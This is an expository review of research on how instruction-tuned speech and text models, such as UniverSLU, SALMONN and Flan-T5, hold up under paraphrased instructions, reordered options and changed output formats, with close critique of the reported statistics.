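# Robustness of instruction-tuned multi-task models to paraphrased prompts and reordered options

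## How one model is told in words which task to do

An instruction-tuned multi-task model is a machine-learning model trained on many tasks at once, using examples that each include a description of the task in ordinary language. After training, a user chooses a task by writing a request. Today's chatbots work this way, as do many models that process sound, images or a robot's camera view. Researchers call such a model robust to wording if it still works when a request uses wording that did not appear in training. It is robust to option order if it gives the same answer when the possible answers are listed in a different order.

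### From task markers to instructions

For a long time speech researchers built a separate model for each task, such as recognising commands or guessing the speaker's mood. A multi-task model does both with one set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which avoids the need to build and run several models. But the same recording can now call for different outputs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) faced this problem when they built Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which they trained on 680,000 hours of audio and describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. A user might want a clip transcribed or translated, and the audio doesn't indicate which.

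A short row of special tokens sets the task in Whisper. A token is a unit of text that a model reads or writes, usually a word or a piece of one. A special token is an extra entry in the vocabulary that stands for a command. One special token stands for the language, the next means either "transcribe" or "translate", and another turns timestamps off. The model starts its output after this row.

Using a special token to mark each task works for a short, fixed list of tasks but gets awkward as the list grows. In *UniverSLU*, Arora, Futami and colleagues (2023) extended Whisper to a dozen types of speech task, at first using these markers. They needed a new marker for every task type. They also added one for every dataset, because datasets label the same thing differently. For example, a request to switch off the lights is "deactivate_lights_none" in one dataset and "switchlightoff" in another.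 Users cannot make up a marker for a task missing from the list, because the model has not learned to interpret a token that never occurred in training.

Instruction tuning replaces the marker with a sentence. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) defines it as finetuning (further training) a language model on a collection of datasets described via instructions. For example, when someone says "down" in a recording, the prompt that goes with it in UniverSLU's version with instructions begins "Classify speech-based commands. The options are 0."go", 1."down", 2."silence"" and continues through the remaining commands. The correct reply is "1".

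The part after the first sentence is the option list. Each option has a label, here a number, and a position in the list. The model outputs the label, so it has to identify the spoken word and then find it in the list.

Training itself is ordinary next-token prediction with one restriction. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_j \log p_\theta(t_{ij} \mid s_i, t_{i,<j}),$$

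where $s_i$ is everything the model receives for example $i$ (the instruction and the input), $t_{ij}$ is the $j$-th token of the correct answer, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The sum runs over answer tokens only. The model gets no credit for predicting the instruction, which enters purely as a condition on the answer.

Wei and colleagues tested whether a written instruction does anything that a marker would not. They trained their model again in two other ways, once with bare inputs and outputs and once with a tag naming the task and dataset in front of each input. Both versions did substantially worse on types of task absent from training. The comparison gives little evidence about tasks the model did train on, where a marker may work just as well.

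Speech research has since moved the same way, with token-based multi-task models evolving into instruction-based ones, according to *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (Ugan, Züfle and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports a variant that had to output a token marking the requested task before answering. This variant misclassified nearly all transcription requests as summarisation requests, and its word error rate of about 79% was far above that of every other version they fine-tuned. The result is evidence against making a model predict the task marker, but not against having the user supply it.

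### A few wordings per task

A wording is one phrasing of a task's instruction. In datasets, it is usually called a template because it has slots that a program fills in from each example. For instance, a template for judging whether one sentence follows from another reads roughly, "If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?", with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the possible answers. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, formally define a template as a function $\mathcal{T}: (X, Y) \mapsto (x, y)$ that takes a raw example $X$ with its raw answer $Y$ and returns an instruction text $x$ with the expected response $y$.

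A model can train on a hundred thousand examples of a task that use only ten wordings of the instruction. Those ten are its seen wordings. Any other wording is an unseen wording, and it is also a paraphrase if it is an instruction for the same task.

The first instruction-tuned text models were trained with small sets of instruction templates. For FLAN, Google's 137-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each by hand. Each training example used one of the ten, chosen at random. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

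T0, described in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), appeared within weeks of FLAN. Its prompts came from an open call, to which 36 people at 24 institutions in eight countries contributed. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should be able to understand the prompt. The organisers also encouraged variety. In one template for spotting duplicate questions, the writer poses as an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts. The organisers excluded prompts that required counting or numerical indexing, so T0 learned to reply with the text of an answer, whereas UniverSLU replies with the answer's number.

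Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) aimed for breadth in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, collecting 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors, with one instruction per task. Each instruction is a full definition of the task, with worked examples of right and wrong answers. The format comes from an earlier set of 61 tasks by Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. They reused the directions that researchers had written for the paid crowdworkers who produced the datasets.

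| Collection | Tasks or datasets | Wordings | Average length in words | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 61 | 61 | 134.4 | dataset researchers, for crowdworkers |
| FLAN | 62 | 620 | 8.2 | the model's developers |
| T0's prompt pool | 177 | 2,073 | 24.8 | 36 contributors |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 | 1,616 | 56.6 | 88 contributors |

Wang and colleagues counted the lengths. The number of wordings per task depends considerably on how a task is defined. Sanh and colleagues report 11.7 prompts per dataset for T0, while Iyer and colleagues, who merged eight such collections, divided T0's pool into 280 tasks and counted 5.7 prompts per task. The merged training set averages only 1.7 prompts per task.

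Iyer and colleagues also show how several of the collections word the same question, which asks whether, after a terrorist set off a bomb, the bomb exploded or someone deactivated it. In Super-NaturalInstructions, a paragraph defines the task and its input format, and the expected answer is "1". In FLAN, a short question about the effect is followed by the two options, and the expected answer is the sentence "The bomb exploded." A wording can therefore determine the form of the answer as well as the question, and an experiment that changes the wording may change both unnoticed. Templates that reverse a task are a more obvious case. They add variety in training but are not paraphrases, and both Iyer and colleagues and Sadrieh and Štefánik checked the templates by hand to remove them.

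Researchers no longer write all prompts by hand. Arora and colleagues asked ChatGPT for rewordings and kept the ones that sounded like something a user would say. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned queries from real users into about 18 million templates, compared with hundreds or thousands in earlier collections. Most of these templates presumably ask for different things, so the figure reflects the range of requests more than the number of wordings a model has seen for each one. Researchers still use the older templates for controlled experiments on wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik, for example, used T0's templates and followed its split, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11.

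### Four kinds of test

Researchers say that a model "generalises to unseen instructions" on the strength of quite different experiments. With the spoken-command model as the example, there are four things one can change:

- The wording. The recordings and the commands come from the same dataset as in training, and the instruction now says something like "Tell me which keyword this person spoke."
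- The dataset. The task is still command recognition, but the commands are new, perhaps in another language, so the option list contains words that the model never had to choose between.
- The task. The model has to decide whether a speaker is asking a question or giving an order, and nothing of the sort occurred in training.
- The order of the options. The prompt is word for word the same except that "down" moves to the top of the list. It now carries the label 0, and the correct reply changes from "1" to "0".

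Papers differ in what they call an unseen task. UniverSLU defines a task as a task type plus a dataset, so a familiar task type on a new dataset counts as unseen. Wei and colleagues are much stricter. They count a dataset as unseen only if training included no dataset from any cluster of similar tasks it belongs to, so they had to train a separate model for each cluster they wanted to test. Iyer and colleagues distinguish three levels of novelty: new examples of a trained task, new datasets from a trained category, and entirely new categories. Their scale does not include new wordings of a trained task.

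A test on a new task nearly always uses new wording too, since the model has never had an instruction for that task. A low score could therefore come from the wording or from the difficulty of the task. Only a test that keeps the task and data fixed can isolate the effect of wording. Researchers must also decide how different the new wording has to be. Arora and colleagues approached this with edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another.

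A model's ability to do new tasks is also separate from how varied its training prompts were. Ugan and colleagues wrote several prompts per task and language, hoping to keep their models from memorising templates, and entered two systems in a 2026 competition that included a surprise task. That task was quality estimation, which means judging how good a translation is. The system that processed the audio directly scored 0.0, while the one that first made a transcript and passed it to a text model scored 0.722. The team trained both on the same data except where they noted otherwise, so the number of wordings in training probably has little to do with the gap.

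For everyday users, failures caused by wording or option order are the hardest to excuse. If a model cannot handle a new kind of task, its makers can state that limit. But people phrase the same request in many ways, and they cannot know which phrasings were in the training set. They list options in whatever order comes to mind, or in the order another program stored them. Neither choice changes what they are asking for. If the answer changes anyway, the user has no reason to suspect the phrasing and will probably believe the wrong answer.

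### Two ways of reading an answer

To score any of these tests, a program has to determine which option the model chose. It can search the model's written reply for the choice, or skip the reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

Reading the answer from a model's reply is sometimes trivial. For multiple-choice questions, Ugan and colleagues strip the spaces from the reply and require exactly one of the letters A to D. Longer replies need more care because they may switch answers partway through or never give a final one. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second language model, instructed to extract the final choice without solving the question. The second model returns an option, a code for "no answer", or a code for several conflicting answers. The share of replies with one clear answer is then a separate result.

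The method based on probabilities works as follows. After reading a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose that after the spoken command it gives 0.70 to "1", 0.20 to "0" and 0.05 to "2", with the rest scattered over other tokens. The program takes "1" as the answer, and the model never writes anything. If an option $C$ consists of several tokens $c_1, \dots, c_k$, its score after prompt $P$ is the sum

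$$\log p(C \mid P) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(c_j \mid P, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1}),$$

and the option with the highest score wins. Every extra token makes the sum smaller or leaves it unchanged, which puts long options at a disadvantage. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore divides the score by the number of tokens, while Sanh and colleagues left it as it was for T0. The evaluation in *PalmX 2025* (2025) avoids the issue by scoring only the labels A to D.

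Wei and colleagues noticed that a model may spread its probability over the many ways to say "yes", so that the plain word "yes" loses to "no". They therefore listed the options in FLAN's prompts to show the model which answers the user wanted. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system for detecting false statements about images that instead adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each label, such as "True", "true" and "TRUE". Its developers like the method because it always gives a readable answer and shows how certain the model was.

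However, these probabilities are often unavailable. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* uses them for models with public weights and generated text for closed ones. At the time of the tests for *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models in the study provided no usable probabilities.

Early language models followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret, so scoring probabilities was the natural choice, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains. Instruction-tuned models write readable answers, and Wang and colleagues already preferred to score those, as the more realistic test. The two methods can disagree about the same model on the same question. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most likely first token with the answer that instruction-tuned models went on to write,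 and found that the first token heavily misrepresented the written answer. The first token was also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. A model can thus look fragile under one method and fairly steady under the other, so robustness scores are hard to compare unless both studies read the answers in the same way.

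## Speech models tested on new wordings and reordered options

Arora and colleagues tested UniverSLU on new wordings and new option orders, always taking the option number the model wrote as its answer. UniverSLU is the medium-sized version of Whisper with further training, and has about 762 million parameters. Its encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder writes text one token at a time, using those vectors and any preceding text.

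### The prompt and its paraphrases

Whisper's decoder has a slot for text that came before the current clip. Arora and colleagues put the instruction and the option list there. The usual special tokens follow, including "transcribe", even when the task is to recognise an emotion, so the model has to learn that the instruction overrides this token. Arora and colleagues also tried replacing "transcribe" with the instruction, which scored about a point lower on emotion recognition and the same on the other two datasets they tried.

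The researchers asked ChatGPT for 15 ways to say, for example, "recognize speech command" without changing the meaning, and repeated the request until they had enough wordings that passed their manual check. For the task of detecting speech in a clip, they rejected "Assess if there is language spoken in the audio" because it could be read as asking which language was spoken. They also rejected a wording about "audible utterances", which might include a dog's barking. The test therefore covers only clear paraphrases and does not show how models handle vague requests like those removed.

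Most of the wordings are short phrases. For spoken commands, the training set includes "Decoding oral requests", "Acknowledging vocal commands" and "Capturing voice-activated orders", and one of the unseen wordings is "Decode vocal orders". Each of its three words has a close match in the training wordings. All 15 training wordings for emotion contain "emotion" or a word built on it, and so do four of the five unseen ones (the fifth asks about "feelings"). A model could pass much of this test by recognizing one keyword. Arora and colleagues required a large average edit distance between new and old wordings, but phrases can differ greatly by that measure and still share a keyword.

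### Results on three datasets

Arora and colleagues ran the tests on a small trial model, which they trained on three datasets before building the full UniverSLU:

- Fluent Speech Commands (FSC) has about 30,000 requests to a home assistant. The model has to name the intent, such as turning off the lights.
- IEMOCAP has about 12 hours of speech, and the model has to say whether the speaker is neutral, happy, sad or angry.
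- Google Speech Commands has recordings of single keywords, such as "go" and "down".

The model trained on about 15 wordings per task, each combined with three random orders of the options. Without shuffling, "down" might always have been option 1, and the model could have learned to answer "1" to the sound of "down" without using the list. Arora and colleagues report that shuffling made the model more stable across option orders and better at new tasks. However, they don't show the results behind this claim, so readers can't tell how much shuffling helps or whether three orders are enough.

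For the test, they averaged the model's accuracy over five unseen wordings, and separately over two different option orders.

| Accuracy (%) | FSC | IEMOCAP | Google Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen wordings | 99.7 | 73.9 | 99.1 |
| Unseen wordings | 99.7 | 73.5 | 99.1 |
| Changed option order | 99.7 | 74.2 | 99.1 |
| Special tokens instead of an instruction | 99.8 | 74.7 | 99.1 |
| Best earlier single-task models | 99.7 | 79.2 | 98.6 |

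The scores on two of the datasets are identical to one decimal place. The model makes almost no mistakes on either, so these results show that the paraphrases did not hurt performance on easy tasks. IEMOCAP is more informative because many of its clips are hard to classify, and a small change to the prompt could alter the answer.

The differences on IEMOCAP are well within chance. Arora and colleagues tested on the dataset's fifth recording session, which contains 1,241 clips according to Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ISA-Bench*, a later benchmark for audio models. If UniverSLU's test used the same clips, the standard error of its accuracy is

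$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.739 \times 0.261}{1241}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is then roughly 2.4 points either way, while the drop from seen to unseen wordings is 0.4 points, about five clips.

This calculation slightly overstates the error, because the same clips appear in each condition. The standard error of the difference depends on how many clips go from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when the prompt changes. If 5% did so under a new wording, it would be about 0.6 points, and a drop of 0.4 would still be weak evidence that the wording matters. Arora and colleagues don't report how many clips changed. They also give only the average over the five wordings, so one wording could have lowered the score by two points while the other four had no effect.

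Mild paraphrases probably have at most a small effect on this model's average accuracy. It is less clear how much the model relies on the instruction at all, because the three tasks have very different recordings and option lists, and the model could infer the task from either.

### What the option list contributes

Arora and colleagues also trained a version without the option list, using the layout in which the instruction replaces "transcribe". Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 61.5% on IEMOCAP, didn't change on FSC, and went from 99.1% to 99.0% on Google Speech Commands. The drop on IEMOCAP is about nine times the standard error, too large to be explained by chance. IEMOCAP has the smallest training set of the three, and perhaps a list of the possible answers helps most when there are few examples to learn them from, but the paper offers no explanation.

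The version without an option list was just as stable under new wordings, scoring 62.0% on IEMOCAP with unseen wordings and 61.5% with seen ones. So the option list can't fully explain UniverSLU's stability. The model might still be inferring the task from the recordings.

### The full model and new tasks

The two versions of the full UniverSLU were trained on 14 and 17 datasets. Their prompts varied less than the trial model's, with ten wordings per task and two option orders for each. Arora and colleagues state that these larger models also cope with new paraphrases, but they base this on the trial and report no test of unseen wordings or changed orders for either version. The statement may well be true, though the larger models have more tasks to tell apart. For instance, they learned to recognise commands from four datasets, and the recordings in one dataset, SLURP, are used both for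 naming the intent and for picking out names and dates.

On most of the 17 datasets, the version with instructions scored about as well as the version with special tokens. The largest exception is ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds in 50 classes, where the version with special tokens scored 73.0% and the version with instructions scored 2.0%, which is chance level. Arora and colleagues suggest that Whisper had too little exposure to non-speech sounds and that 1,600 training clips were too few to make up for it. But the version with special tokens started from the same Whisper model and used the same clips. The option list may be a better explanation. In the example prompt, the first option is "audio_class:17", a code that doesn't describe the sound. The model would have had to learn what each of the 50 codes stood for and then find the right one in a shuffled list.

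New tasks were harder than new wordings. The 14-dataset model had never trained on SNIPS, another collection of voice-assistant requests, and its F1 score there was 44.6. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Random guessing scored 19.7, and a model trained on SNIPS scored 96.3. On an Arabic emotion dataset, the two versions reached 38.8% and 41.7%, compared with 25.0% for guessing.

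Both versions of UniverSLU did worse than random guessing on a new type of task, which was to decide whether an utterance in a conversation was a question, a piece of information, a directive or a commitment. The 14-dataset version got 17.6% right and the 17-dataset version 19.3%. Random guessing among the four options gives 25.0%, and always choosing the most common one gives 45.5%. With 4,758 test utterances, the scores are too low to be due to chance, so the models must have favoured options that were usually wrong. Yet every output was one of the listed options, so UniverSLU had learned to answer from an option list even when it couldn't do the task. Its stability under paraphrase was shown only on tasks it already knew.

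### Audio models built on language models

Most later audio models join an audio encoder to a large language model. These language models were usually trained on far more instructions than Whisper's decoder, so wording may matter less to them. Lin, Freeman and Thickstun (2026) make this argument in *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models*. They asked older models about the instruments, genre and composer of a piece of music, phrasing each question three ways. F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) changed by up to about 0.10. They describe newer models as largely insensitive to such changes and attribute this to their stronger language models.

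However, they didn't test the newer models on these phrasings. They did test them on a version of the question that lists the possible answers, and several models' scores changed sharply. When the prompt listed 13 instruments, Music Flamingo's score for naming those in a recording fell from 0.766 to 0.371, Audio Flamingo 3's from 0.728 to 0.372, and Qwen2-Audio's from 0.657 to 0.289. The scores fell because all three models named too many of the listed instruments. Qwen3-Omni's and Google's Gemini 3's scores barely changed on this task, and Gemini 3's rose from 0.274 to 0.475 when it got a list of genres. Adding a list does more than rephrase a question, but the user still wants the same information. An option list raised UniverSLU's accuracy on emotions by 11 points but roughly halved the scores of some much larger models. The main difference may be that UniverSLU had trained on prompts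 with lists.

A direct test of paraphrases supports part of the claim. In *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) tested four models on three benchmarks covering speech, music and other sounds. They used two language models to write six new wordings of each question and kept the recordings and options unchanged. Across the seven versions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.5 to 1.4 points, and the gap between the best and worst versions was 1.4 to 4.6 points. These differences are small, but on average two wordings of the same question led to different answers 10 to 21% of the time.

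The results give little evidence that a stronger language model is the reason. Audio Flamingo 2, the smallest of the four models at 3.2 billion parameters, varied about as much as models more than twice its size. The wording a benchmark uses also matters. For Kimi-Audio, the original wording was the best of the seven on two of the three benchmarks, so the standard score slightly overstates what a user would get.

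Rewording the options hurt accuracy far more than rewording the question. When López and colleagues paraphrased only the wrong options, Audio Flamingo 2's accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 27.1% to 63.0%. They suspect that models tend to choose long options, since the paraphrases averaged 6.1 words and the originals 4.3. Three of the four models chose the longest option about half the time, while it was correct 45% of the time. This might explain some of the drop, though a paraphrase can also make a wrong option sound more plausible.

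Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, found even smaller effects of rewording questions. Their benchmark tests whether models claim to hear things that are absent from a recording. They paraphrased 1,000 of its questions by hand and ran five models on both versions. All five were less accurate on the paraphrases, by 0.2 to 1.8 points and by 0.7 on average, but with 1,000 questions most of these drops could be due to chance. The models were also not very accurate to begin with, averaging 47.9% on a benchmark with many yes-or-no questions. A model that tends to say "yes" whatever it hears will be robust to rewording because its answers depend little on the question.

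### Capitals, constraints and output formats

Other changes to an instruction can have large effects. In *AHAMask*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SALMONN, which combines two audio encoders with a 13-billion-parameter language model. They wrote a general instruction for each of seven tasks the model had been trained on. They then changed the punctuation or capitalisation, rewrote the instruction at three levels of complexity, or, for classification tasks, added the possible answers. The model's decoding involved no randomness, so any difference in the output came from the prompt.

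With the general instruction, SALMONN's word error rate in transcription was 2.1% on clean recordings and just under 5% on harder ones. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. When Guo and colleagues put the instruction in capitals, the rate rose to 12%, because the model repeated itself or wrote upper-case speech sounds in place of words. When they added "Male or Female" to the question about a speaker's gender, the model answered "Male" almost every time. Long and complex instructions usually worsened performance too, especially in transcription and emotion recognition. The model was more robust in translation and in checking whether two clips have the same speaker.

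These results differ greatly from UniverSLU's, but the tests were also different. Arora and colleagues tested UniverSLU with short, tidy paraphrases in the same style as the training wordings. Their prompts always had an option list in the same format and were never in all capitals. The two studies are compatible if a model copes well with new wording in a familiar kind of prompt but struggles when the kind of prompt is unfamiliar.

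*ISA-Bench* covers a wider range of changes. Li and colleagues ran nine audio models, including GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on transcription, translation, emotion recognition, gender recognition and audio captioning. They varied three things:

- the wording, including letter case, punctuation, complexity, and errors of grammar or vocabulary
- the output format, such as a bare answer, a fixed prefix, or JSON, a structured format that programs can read
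- the number of tasks in one instruction, from one to three

No model was best throughout. Among the stronger models compared in detail, Qwen2-Audio had the best transcription scores when the wording varied and the worst when the output format varied. Every model tested on combined requests did worse on each task than when given that task alone.

The scoring makes it difficult to say how much of this is due to wording. A reply in the wrong format counts as empty, even if it contains the correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most changes but often failed to produce valid JSON, and correcting the format of those replies alone raised its overall score to 80 out of 100. The overall score is also an awkward measure of sensitivity. Li and colleagues draw each model's results as a polygon, with one corner for each type of change, and report its area as a share of the maximum. The best models reached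 only about half, but area grows with the square of the scores. A model that was weaker than the best one but perfectly steady, at 71% of the maximum on every corner, would also get half.

Li and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen2-Audio by training it further on varied instructions. The share of replies that followed the instructions rose by about 9% when the wording varied and by 56% when the format varied, and it doubled for combined tasks. However, the model lost some of its earlier abilities. It sometimes produced only a few stock replies similar to those in its training data, and after training on combined tasks it sometimes refused to answer. More varied training can therefore help with one kind of prompt but weaken other abilities, at least when the extra training is this narrow.

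### Removing the instruction

Guo and colleagues also ran SALMONN without any instruction, and then with a replacement for it. The replacement works on the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in the input. SALMONN's language model has 1,600 of them. In each layer $i$, the model normally adds up the outputs of its $h$ heads. *AHAMask* gives every head a switch $m_{i,j}$, which is either 0 or 1, so that the sum becomes

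$$\mathrm{MHA}_i(X) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} m_{i,j}\, Y^{(i,j)} W_O^{(i,j)},$$

where $Y^{(i,j)}$ is the output of head $j$ and $W_O^{(i,j)}$ is a matrix that converts it to the size the next part of the model needs. Training finds a setting of the switches for each task and changes nothing else in the model.

| SALMONN | With instruction | Without instruction | Switches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, clean speech (word error rate, %, lower is better) | 2.10 | 12.00 | 2.10 |
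| Speaker's gender (accuracy, %) | 96.79 | 0.00 | 98.05 |
| Emotion (accuracy, %) | 69.70 | 0.00 | 70.02 |
| Same speaker or not (accuracy, %) | 93.49 | 0.00 | 93.24 |
| Translation into Mandarin (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 34.48 | 15.14 | 33.90 |

Guessing would get about half the gender questions right, so to score zero without an instruction, the model's replies can hardly have contained the labels. It could still partly transcribe speech, and its error rate on clean speech was about the same as the 12% it had with an instruction in capitals. The zeros show that SALMONN needs something in the prompt to indicate that a classification is wanted, but not how closely it follows the details.

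With the switches, SALMONN did about as well as with a good instruction, and for transcription they turned off only 75 of the 1,600 heads. The benefit was greater when the model had to do two tasks at once. When the instruction asked for the speaker's gender and then a transcript, SALMONN produced the right format 98.6% of the time, but this fell to 16.0% when the instruction asked for the transcript first. The switches raised the lower figure to 97.6%.

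This method avoids sensitivity to wording because there are no words to vary. But it shares the main drawback of special tokens, since each task needs its own setting, learned from labelled examples, and a user can't ask for anything new.

Many speech recognisers avoid unseen wordings more simply, by always using the same prompt, but the choice of prompt can still matter. In *Reducing Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-based Speech Recognition Through Learnable Projection*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) trained a separate recogniser for each of ten prompts and tested each one with the prompt it had trained on. On a set of telephone conversations, word error rates ranged from 25.3% to 29.3%. The standard prompt, "Transcribe speech to text", had the highest rate, while a recogniser with no written prompt had a rate of 27.0%. Burdisso and colleagues trained one model per prompt and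 dataset, so some of the gap may come from chance differences between training runs.

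## Unseen wordings in text models

UniverSLU performed almost as well when its instructions used wordings it had not seen, but Sun, Shaib and Wallace found in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) that text models of the same period lost accuracy. They tested three model families. Flan-T5 is Google's T5 further trained on a larger successor to the FLAN collection, Alpaca is Meta's LLaMA trained on instructions that another language model wrote, and T0++ is a version of T0 trained on more datasets.

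### Instructions from 36 students

Sun and colleagues recruited 36 graduate students in natural language processing, who wrote 319 instructions as they would normally address an instruction-tuned model. Some instructions had to suit every subject in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The others were for individual tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a collection of varied and often unusual tests. The comparison used 20 of these instructions for MMLU and ten for each of 14 BIG-bench tasks.

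Sun and colleagues took the seen wordings from the models' own training collections. They picked general instructions that fit any task of a given type, such as a request to choose one category for a text from a list. They found 50 of these for question answering in the Flan collection, but only seven for yes-or-no tasks in the T0 collection. The models had been trained on these wordings, though generally with other tasks. The researchers counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

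| Change in accuracy with unseen wordings (points) | MMLU | BIG-bench question answering | BIG-bench yes-or-no | BIG-bench several categories | Overall | Overall accuracy with seen wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 | 57.3 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 | 61.4 |
| T0++, 11 billion | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 | 52.6 |
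| Alpaca, 7 billion | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 | 44.1 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 | 49.1 |

Every model did worse overall, by 3.8 points on average. The paper's text gives larger losses, more than five points on average and 6.9 for the largest Flan-T5. The results for individual datasets support the smaller numbers in the table.

A few datasets account for the largest losses in those results. The "several categories" column covers only two datasets. On one, which asks the model to name the language of a text, Alpaca-7B did slightly better with unseen wordings. On the other, a fact-checking test called VitaminC, its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 18.1%, well below the third expected from random guessing among three answers. T0++ had a similarly large drop on WinoWhy, which tests explanations of what a pronoun refers to. Its accuracy there fell from 99.6%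 to 60.9%, while its average loss on the other three yes-or-no datasets was 2.3 points. The largest Flan-T5 lost accuracy on ten of the 14 BIG-bench datasets and gained on four.

Scores also differ widely from one unseen wording to another. On a task about describing computer code, the largest Flan-T5 averaged 83.6% on seen wordings, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points across wordings. On the students' wordings, the mean was 72.9% and the standard deviation 22.2 points, so at least one of them must have failed badly. This variation matters more to a user than the average loss, because a user normally writes one instruction and has no others to compare it with.

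Familiarity may not be the only cause of the gap. The people who build training collections check and polish their templates, and the students' instructions may have been less clear. Testing each model on wordings that another model was trained on would help separate these explanations, since those wordings would be unfamiliar but equally polished.

Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with five sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and found no sign that the gap between seen and unseen wordings closes as models grow. On the BIG-bench question-answering datasets, it widened. The smallest model scored about three points higher with unseen wordings, while the other four lost 2.0, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.2 points, from smallest to largest. However, the smallest model averaged only 28% with seen wordings, so it had little accuracy to lose.

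### Wrong instructions and distant ones

The best-known result in the paper comes from a test of whether familiarity matters more than meaning. On seven BIG-bench datasets, Sun and colleagues gave the largest Flan-T5 six kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Wording seen in training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the most similar training task | yes | 60.5 |
| Taken from an unrelated training task with the same kind of output | yes | 57.4 |
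| Written by the students | no | 56.8 |
| Written by the task's designer | no | 56.4 |
| Random text | no | 39.3 |
| The most similar training instruction, negated | no | 30.0 |

The model scored higher with wrong instructions it had seen before than with correct instructions it had not. Sun and colleagues conclude that models of this size may rely too much on having seen an instruction before. But the margin is at most 1.0 point, and accuracy varied by about two points from one wrong instruction to another. The wrong instructions beat both kinds of correct instruction on only three of the seven datasets. Their lead over the designers' instructions comes entirely from one dataset, about the meaning of combined concepts, where they scored 78.9% and the designer's instruction scored 58.3%. Without that dataset, the designers' instructions lead by 2.3 points.

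The safer conclusion is that a wrong but familiar instruction did about as well as a correct but new one, which is still a poor result for a model meant to follow instructions. The instruction did make a difference, since random text lowered the score by about 20 points. The score for negated instructions is harder to interpret because the model was instructed not to do the task, so a wrong answer could mean that it followed the instruction.

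Sun and colleagues then tested whether the loss grows as a new wording differs more from the seen ones. For each prompt, they took the vector that Flan-T5 computed in its second-to-last layer just before the first word of its answer, and measured the straight-line distance to the vector for the nearest seen wording. The average distance and the loss were both smallest on MMLU (19.8 and 0.5 points) and largest on BIG-bench question answering (37.9 and 3.4 points). The other two task types fell in between.

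The pattern rests on only four averages, and it was much weaker across individual wordings. More distant wordings tended to do worse, but the p-value was 0.08, which means chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 8% of the time. Distance inside the model may be part of the explanation, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular wording will fail.

### Worked examples in the prompt

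A user can also add a few solved examples to the instruction to show the model what to do. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, trained T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on tasks left out of training, with and without two such examples. They first deleted, replaced or shuffled words in the instructions, and finally swapped each instruction for another task's.

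The 3-billion-parameter model was quite sensitive to changes in the instruction when the prompt had no examples. On dialogue act recognition, which means classifying the kind of remark a speaker makes, it scored 43.2% with the original instruction. Deleting common words such as "you" and "the" lowered the score to 28.7%, shuffling all the words to 7.8%, and using another task's instruction to 2.7%. With two examples in the prompt, the scores were 57.0%, 49.9%, 49.7% and 33.8%, respectively. When the examples were correct, even a wrong instruction helped somewhat, or at least did limited harm.

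Gu and colleagues also tested real paraphrases. Three graduate students each wrote a new definition for 23 tasks, and two other people checked that the definitions were valid and different enough from the original. The 11-billion-parameter model lost an average of 0.8 points across 12 task categories, and as many as 5.3 points in the category that involves working out which words refer to the same thing. But the prompts always included examples, and the study did not test the same paraphrases without them. It therefore shows that examples protect a model against damaged instructions and that paraphrases do little harm when examples are present, but not how much the examples protect against paraphrasing.

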